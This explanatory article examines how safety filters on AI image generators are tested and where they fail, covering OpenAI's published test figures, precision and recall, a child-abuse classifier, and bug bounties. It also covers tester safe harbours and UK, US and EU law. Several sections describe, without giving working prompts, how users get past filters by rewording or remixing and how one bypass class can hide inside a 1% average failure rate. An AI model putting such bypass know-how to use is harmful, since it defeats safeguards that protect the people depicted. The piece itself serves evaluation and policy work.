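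To find such damage before release, a provider needs to test the filter on two kinds of harmless prompts. Prompts close to the forbidden category, such as mimes and painted football fans, show where the new filter goes wrong. A random sample of ordinary requests shows how many people the errors will affect. This sample has to be large, because even a filter that blocks none of 3,000 random harmless prompts could have a false-block rate of up to about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

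People can correct some of the remaining errors, but not all of them. At OpenAI's scale, a 0.1% rate would wrongly block 4 million pictures in a week. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 33,000 hours, the weekly work of more than 800 full-time staff. A provider can instead have people check a sample of each filter's blocks and use their verdicts to correct the classifier.

Suspensions deserve individual review because a user suspended by mistake loses access to the product and can't just try another prompt, as they could after a mistaken refusal. The Daily Dot reported on a Midjourney user named Boucher, who said the company had banned him after he came across a gap in its filter while making pictures of a dystopian resort. Midjourney acknowledges in its guidelines that prompts occasionally produce forbidden pictures by accident, and asks users to delete them. An automatic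 rule that counts forbidden pictures can't distinguish these accidents from deliberate attempts. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation has a better chance, although that again means reading what the user wrote.

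## What providers' own tests show

A provider can test its safety filters more thoroughly than any outsider because it can see both what they blocked and what they let through. OpenAI published such a test in September 2026 for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the version before the current one.

### OpenAI's test of Images 2.5

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks and ran them through the whole safety stack. Each prompt could end in a harmless picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that reached the user. It tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and ran the same prompts on Images 2.0, its April model.

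| Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer forbidden pictures than Images 2.0, but OpenAI reports that neither this difference nor the difference in any single category was statistically significant.

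The evidence is stronger that more prompts ended in a harmless picture and fewer in a block. These overall shifts were significant for both models. Either the generator had become more likely to draw something harmless, or the filters had stopped blocking some prompts that would have produced harmless pictures anyway. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so up to about three would look significant by chance if nothing had changed. Twelve looked significant, which suggests that most of the shift is real, although the comparisons overlap.

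The results for Sunburst varied widely by category. The last column, calculated from OpenAI's figures, gives blocks as a share of prompts that did not produce a harmless picture.

| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
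| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Only one in ten sexual prompts led to a harmless picture, so safety in that category depended almost entirely on the filters, which worked well. Most wrongdoing prompts led to harmless pictures, but the filters stopped only 78% of the rest. If a future generator followed wrongdoing prompts as readily as this one followed sexual prompts, and the filters still stopped 78%, about 20% of wrongdoing prompts would produce a forbidden picture. The 78% may be too high, because some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures.

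The "Other" category matters most for bypasses because OpenAI put jailbreak attempts there, along with requests based on images, fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, and religious satire. The category's 1.64% is an average over all of these, so readers can't tell from it how well the filters resist remixing.

OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but the smallest set of sexual prompts that fits its percentages is 193, with one forbidden picture from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0. Even if Sunburst avoided three of the earlier failures and added none, a three-to-nothing split in either direction would happen by chance one time in four. For extremism, the smallest set is 39 prompts, and a filter that let through 7% of such prompts would still have about a one-in-20 chance of a perfect score on a set that small.

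### Why a working bypass can hide behind a 1% failure rate

A low average failure rate in a test can hide a kind of prompt that often gets past the filter, which is what users look for. Suppose a provider tests its clown filter on 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 classes of rewording, and ten get through. The overall failure rate is 1%, but if all ten belong to the same class, that class works half the time, and a user who learns of it can use only that class.

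A class that the test leaves out doesn't affect the result. Suppose users discover a 51st class that works 60% of the time. The provider's test still gives 1% because its prompts haven't changed. If the provider then adds 20 prompts from the new class and 12 succeed, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%. To reveal a problem like this, a provider would have to publish the result for its worst class as well as the average.

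OpenAI acknowledges that its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts and to the model and filters it tested. A low failure rate in the Images 2.0 card is therefore consistent with the altered joke prompt that B2B News reported in June, two months after the card was published.

The choice of prompts also affects results for the same product. In April, OpenAI reported that the filters for Images 2.0 missed 3.9% of forbidden pictures. Its September figures imply that they missed about 6.6% (1.64 out of 24.74). The filters may not have become worse. Between the two reports, OpenAI moved from matching pictures against a list of categories towards judging the harm they could do, and the two calculations may not treat blocked prompts in the same way. This makes comparisons between cards unreliable, so it was useful that OpenAI tested the old model again alongside the new ones.

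Another weakness is that software decided which pictures were forbidden. For the April card, OpenAI took the consensus of ten automatic judgements, which reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of mistakes that all ten share. If the labelling software and the filter both fail to recognise the same kind of forbidden picture, the filter lets it through and the test counts it as harmless.

Even rare labelling errors could matter, because so many of the pictures were labelled harmless. If 1% of the Sunburst pictures labelled harmless were really forbidden, the share of prompts that produced a forbidden picture would rise from 1.09% to 1.86%. If some pictures labelled forbidden were really harmless, that share would fall. A provider could estimate both error rates by having people check a random sample of the pictures given each label.

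A test made up entirely of prompts meant to cause trouble also can't measure false blocks. OpenAI (2025) reported both unsafe results and wrongful refusals in its system card for the image model added to ChatGPT in March 2025. Adding refusals by the chat model to the other filters lowered the share of unsafe results in one test from 3.1% to 2.5%, but raised the share of wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%.

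### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of forbidden pictures that it flags, so a recall of 95% means it misses one in 20. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are forbidden. Flagging every picture would give perfect recall but very low precision.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, and offered it free to organisations that pass vetting. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material, helped train and evaluate it. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports results on a prepared set of images ("offline") separately from results in live use ("online"), and devotes a section to understanding precision in live use.

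Precision falls when a filter moves from the laboratory to live use because forbidden pictures are much rarer there. The table compares the two settings for a hypothetical filter that catches 95% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones. The live column assumes that 0.1% of the 4 billion pictures people make each week with OpenAI's tools break the rules.

| | Laboratory set | One week of live use |
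|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pictures | 1,000 | 4 million |
| Permitted pictures | 1,000 | 3,996 million |
| Forbidden pictures flagged | 950 | 3.8 million |
| Permitted pictures flagged | 5 | about 20 million |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 99.5% | 16% |

The filter is equally good in both columns. With b as the share of pictures that are forbidden (the base rate) and f as the share of permitted pictures that the filter wrongly flags, the general formula is

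precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

For live use, this gives a precision of 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.004995), or about 16%. Catching every forbidden picture would raise it only to 17%. To reach 50%, the provider would have to cut f from 0.5% to just under 0.1%.

A second check can raise precision. If another filter with the same error rates examined only the 24 million flagged pictures, and its errors were unrelated to the first filter's, it would confirm about 3.6 million forbidden pictures and wrongly confirm about 100,000 permitted ones, for a precision of 97%. Recall would fall from 95% to 90% because the second filter would clear some forbidden pictures that the first had caught. Real filters share some of their errors, so the gain in precision would be smaller.

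The precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flagged picture. If the flag is wrong, sending the picture to a slower check does little harm, refusing it annoys a customer, and reporting someone to the police could ruin an innocent person's life.

### What the child-abuse classifier achieved

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also estimated that a flag would be about twice as likely to be correct, which follows from the first estimate. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%. A starting precision of 40% would rise to 77%.

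Finding as many images as before means that recall stayed about the same, but it doesn't show that recall was high, because neither count includes abusive images that both tools missed.

Three early users of the classifier reported results that seem to conflict but measure different things.

- At fal, which runs image and video models for other companies, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as abuse material that nobody had identified before. This is precision at a strict threshold, so it leaves out the less certain flags.
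- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That isn't precision, because a company may have other reasons for banning or not banning a user.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, for one type of material.

An overall recall figure can also hide that a classifier misses more abuse of some groups of children than others. OpenAI broke down its results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. At those rates, it would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing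 Black people, and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for each of the other groups. The tags are estimates, and the test images may not match what circulates online, but a gap this wide is a strong reason to find the cause before relying on the classifier alone.

Vera Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, doubts that anyone can establish error rates for such tools. In Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, she argues that a tool for finding known abuse images can be tested against a list of them, but that for images nobody has seen before "there is no answer sheet". That overstates the problem when new images resemble old ones, because a tester can keep some confirmed images out of the training data and check whether the classifier finds them. Her argument is much stronger for kinds of image that no investigator has come across, and it applies equally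 to bypasses that no tester has thought of.

According to Wilde, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia found that research classifiers wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of the harmless images among seized material, including pictures of flowers. They accepted this because missing evidence was the greater risk. Such a classifier can save investigators a great deal of work among seized images, where abuse material may be common. But if the filter in the table wrongly flagged 6% of permitted pictures, its precision in live use would be below 2%.

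Even a correct flag can point to the wrong person. In 2024, the same prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations after software correctly flagged abuse material, because criminals had posted it from other people's hijacked social media accounts. OpenAI also warns that a score can't establish abuse without expert review, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026).

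### Comparing providers

Readers can't use OpenAI's figures to rank it against its competitors, because each provider sets its own rules and decides how hard its own test is. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the other developers of classifiers that detect new child-abuse images publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether those products have the same racial gap.

Fear of criticism or legal liability helps explain why providers don't publish such results. A company that reports a recall of 61.3% for one group gives critics a figure to quote, even if a competitor that publishes nothing has a worse classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the children are at risk whether or not anyone publishes the figure, and they cite evidence that transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. The risk that abusers might use published results to find a filter's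 weak spots is a poor reason to withhold a rate for a broad category such as wrongdoing, because the rate gives them no wording to try.

Outside tests fill some of the gap for image generators. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of models from several companies, gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on a standard set of prompts. Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 40%. These results aren't directly comparable with the 1.09% in OpenAI's test, because the prompts and the definition of "safe" were different. For example, the outside test has a category for disturbing content, which doesn't necessarily break a provider's rules.

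The same evaluation found that Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts so that the pictures came out tamer, while Seedream tended either to block a request or to let it through, and what got past its filters was often extremely toxic. The two scores don't reflect this difference. Two generators could have the same failure rate even if one produced mildly unpleasant pictures and the other horrifying ones, so a useful test would measure how severe failures are as well as how often they occur.

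For video, OpenAI's system card for the now-withdrawn Sora 2 gave figures for both kinds of error. Other providers describe their safeguards without figures. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-generation company Runway, lists checks of users' material against known abuse images, a classifier for unknown ones, and further classifiers for attempts to create such material. A list like this shows users what a provider looks for, but they need error rates to judge how often it succeeds.

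A fair comparison of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI would need one set of prompts, one definition of a prohibited image, and human checks on a sample of the labels. It would also need harmless prompts and separate results for rewording and remixing. An independent body could keep the prompts secret so that no provider could train on them, but it would have to replace them regularly as users found new bypasses.

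## What users may test, and what they gain by reporting

Outsiders who test an image filter usually break the provider's rules. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The clause makes no exception for research, so it applies even to someone who plans to report the forbidden picture. OpenAI can suspend or delete the account of anyone who breaches the terms, although the user can appeal. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), people who circumvent its safeguards may also face "other penalties".

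Such rules are standard. Gao and colleagues found them in all 14 products they examined in late 2024. But providers' terms differ in other ways, which complicates testing several products. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared what the terms of five language-model providers, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, meant for academic researchers in November 2025, and found substantial variation.

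X made its rule more explicit in January 2026. In December 2025, PiunikaWeb reported that the new terms would forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" when users aimed to override safety controls. Users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. In its own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), X mentioned only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and told users that they were responsible for their prompts and the results.

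The new terms took effect on 15 January, after the surge in Grok pictures had peaked. Most of those pictures had not required a bypass.

### What the bounty schemes pay for

Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2023, Microsoft's bounty staff rejected a working image bypass because a forbidden picture did not count as a security vulnerability. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not security vulnerabilities, but it excludes most image bypasses.

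OpenAI's announcement (2026) invites reports of AI agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's confidential information, and weak account controls, such as a way to evade a ban. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may still reward other flaws, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and the company can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The announcement does not state reward amounts.

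A way to make sexual pictures of real people might qualify, because the harm is obvious. The requirement for a discrete repair is harder to meet. A report meets it most easily when one phrase or setting is at fault, because the fix is narrow. A report that exposes a whole class of wordings the classifier can't recognise would be more useful to OpenAI, but the repair could take weeks of retraining. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that the scheme excludes issues that are widely known or easy to find, which rules out much of what an ordinary user is likely to come across.

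OpenAI pays for jailbreaks when it considers the danger serious enough. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. That programme is private, and entrants must defeat a challenge OpenAI set in advance, so both sides can tell whether someone has won. It is harder to judge whether an image is forbidden, and an open offer to pay for forbidden images could bring in thousands of borderline cases.

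A provider could avoid some of this by setting a fixed challenge with harmless content. For example, it could forbid pictures of clowns on special test accounts and pay anyone who managed to generate one. The provider would learn which kinds of rewording and remixing got around the filters, and nobody would have to make an abusive picture. However, the challenge would miss weaknesses specific to sexual or violent content.

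Google's AI bug bounty, which opened in October 2025, also excluded jailbreaks and directed people to report harmful content through the feedback tools in each product. Someone who reports a bypass that way probably won't be paid. OpenAI's terms let the company use feedback "without restriction or compensation".

### Why someone might post a bypass instead

A user who asks for a circus portrait might get a clown that the filter should have blocked, without having tried to bypass anything. A single picture could be a fluke, so to write a useful report she would have to run the prompt again, perhaps dozens of times. She would then be bypassing the filter on purpose, from an account that carries her name and perhaps her payment details.

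She probably wouldn't be paid, and she might not get an answer. Even Mindgard, a professional security company, received only an automated reply when it told OpenAI about the altered joke prompt.

If she posts the prompt on a forum under a pseudonym, other people can test it the same evening and credit her for finding it. She may also think posting will get the gap closed sooner, since providers have acted fastest when forbidden pictures were already public. Posting a prompt that produces a picture of a clown would do no harm, but if the prompt produced sexual pictures of real people, abusers would have it before the provider could respond, and the people in the pictures would be harmed.

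This reasoning is based on the rules and past cases, and it doesn't show how many users post. Still, providers could make reporting more attractive at little expense. They could promise that promptly reporting a bypass found by accident won't count against the user's account, and tell the user when they have fixed it.

### Proposals to protect testers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two promises to good-faith testers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue testers who followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies would not choose who evaluates them.

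A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), proposes a standard form for describing AI flaws, broader disclosure schemes with legal protection for testers, and a shared system that would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. Such a system could have alerted xAI to the altered joke prompt in May 2026, two months before Mindgard reported that it worked on Grok. But each additional recipient also increases the risk that a working bypass will leak.

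The argument for a safe harbour is that the present rules deter honest testers more than abusers. A student who values her account may stop testing when she reads the terms, but someone who wants sexual pictures of a classmate has already decided to break them. The provider therefore gains little protection from abusers and loses reports from honest outsiders, some of whom would notice harms that its own staff miss.

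Opponents can reply that abusers would claim the same protection. A man with 50 sexual pictures of a classmate could say he was testing the filter, and his requests might look much like a researcher's in the provider's logs.

Conditions on the safe harbour could answer most of this objection. It could cover only people who report their findings within days, don't use anyone's likeness without consent, and keep the method and pictures private until the provider has had time to act. The man with the 50 pictures fails the second condition, whatever he says about his motives. A more careful abuser could report one bypass and keep another secret, but the safe harbour wouldn't cover the second, so the provider would be no worse off than it is now.

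Requiring testers to register would tighten the rules further, but it would exclude people who find a gap by accident, since they would have had no reason to register beforehand. These people need a separate, simpler protection.

### The limit on testing for child abuse imagery

A provider can promise not to sue or suspend a tester, but it can't give anyone permission to commit a crime. In the UK and the United States, producing a realistic sexual image of a child is a crime even if a computer generates it and the person only wants to test a filter. Someone who receives such an image by accident should not repeat the prompt to confirm the fault before reporting it.

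British law also prevented developers from doing this kind of safety testing, the technology news site DIGIT reported, because creating or possessing the material would make them criminally liable. In November 2025, the government announced that "authorised testers" from technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

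The change became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a guide by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June as the date the Act would take effect.

According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Act lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess generators of child abuse images for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what the models can do. This doesn't allow every developer or charity to start testing. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences, but none of these provisions protects volunteers.

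US federal law had no equivalent permission when Britain announced its plan. It does have a narrow defence to possession charges for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. That might help a user whose harmless prompt produced an illegal image, but not someone who ran hundreds of tests.

Providers can check parts of a safety stack without creating such images. They can send forbidden requests to the prompt check with the generator switched off. They can also test the classifier that checks finished pictures by working with an organisation that lawfully handles abuse material, as OpenAI did with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Outsiders can't switch off the generator in a public product, so this testing has to be left to providers and the bodies that governments authorise.

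### What the EU ban asks of providers

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. It is known as a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, but it can also apply to general image generators.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that introduced the ban, forbids companies from offering a system whose purpose is to make this material. It also applies to systems made for other purposes if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Companies may offer such a system only if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

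Rewording a prompt or altering a photograph doesn't modify the system, so the provider has to plan for both. Euronews (2026) described this as a duty to stop users from getting past filters with clever prompts or small changes to images.

The ban covers a narrower range of pictures than most providers' own rules do. The table shows how the ban applies to several kinds of pictures, based on the recitals (the introductory passages that explain an EU law) published by the Council of the EU (2026).

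| Picture | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude of an identifiable adult who did not consent | Yes |
| The same adult in a bikini | No, if no intimate parts are visible and there is no sexually explicit activity |
| Nude of an adult who gave explicit consent | No |
| Nude of an invented adult | No |
| Cartoonish or physically impossible nude | No, unless it is child sexual abuse material |
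| Realistic sexual image of a child, real or invented | Yes, with narrow exceptions under national law |
| Gory picture without sexual content | No |

Many of the pictures in outside counts of Grok's output showed people in underwear or swimwear, so the ban would probably not cover them. It would probably not cover the purely violent pictures that Mindgard got from ChatGPT either.

For the pictures it covers, the ban comes close to requiring providers to act once they know of a bypass. A provider that hears of a working bypass and does nothing risks having an illegal product on the market. The recitals say that adequate corrective measures should follow when someone observes or reports circumvention, provided the measures are reasonable for that system. They also list "notice and action mechanisms" for reporting misuse among the possible safeguards. A provider whose reporting address sends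 only automated replies would struggle to show that it met this standard, unless it could prove that staff had acted on the reports.

The law's recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a filter doesn't have to be perfect. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for every AI system it tested, according to a BBC story republished by Graphic Online. Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when somebody jailbreaks their systems. The final text gives providers much of that protection, but only if they also deal with misuse they learn about.

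It is less clear how often a bypass has to work before its result counts as "reproducible". A bypass that works once in 50 tries would frustrate a single user but could produce thousands of pictures on a busy service. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

The EU hasn't set a deadline for fixing bypasses either. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, while US and UK rules now allow 48 hours. Those 48 hours are for removing the image, not for fixing the bypass that produced it. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* draws a similar distinction between US and UK regulators, who concentrate on posted content, and the EU, which concentrates on the systems that generate it.

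US federal law also requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but that duty too covers only the material, not the gap in the filter. Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits over Grok may show whether consumer-protection law extends to such gaps.

In the EU, someone whose report a provider ignores can now take it elsewhere. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that people can complain to the authorities or go to court, and links to a complaint tool for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The risk of a fine gives providers a much stronger reason to read user reports than a bounty does, at least for sexual pictures.

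The same day, the Commission sent its first requests for information, about access to nudification apps, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The choice makes sense because people who use those apps don't need a bypass. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live manipulated pictures of eight members, all women, but found 22 members on pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait.

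### Unpaid testers or contributors to abuse

Providers' terms treat people who share bypasses more like contributors to abuse than unpaid testers, because they penalize a bypass whatever the user's purpose. Under the EU law, purpose matters. The law forbids "deployers" to use a system with the aim of making the banned material, including by bypassing its safeguards, but it exempts accidental results. For child sexual abuse material, its recitals also accept red teaming where national law provides a defence.

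Most private users may not count as deployers. Euronews reported that the ban covers users who exploit an AI system to make this content, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of his neighbour at home would therefore probably fall under national criminal law instead.

The same documents give the first view some support. OpenAI reserves the right to use people's feedback for free, and under EU law, providers are expected to act on reports of circumvention, many of which can come only from someone who has got past a filter or watched others do it. Testing can also be distressing. Jim Nightingale, who found the ChatGPT flaw while working for the security company Mindgard, told the BBC that the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears". A volunteer doing the same work would have no employer to turn to.

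Which view is right depends mostly on whom a person tells first and who appears in the pictures. Someone who privately reports a way to get gory pictures of invented people, and waits for a repair, has done the same work that Mindgard does as a business, but without pay. Posting a way to undress women in photographs, with a real woman as the example, contributes to abuse even if the provider later learns from the post. OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards applies to both people, and OpenAI probably wouldn't pay either of them a bounty.
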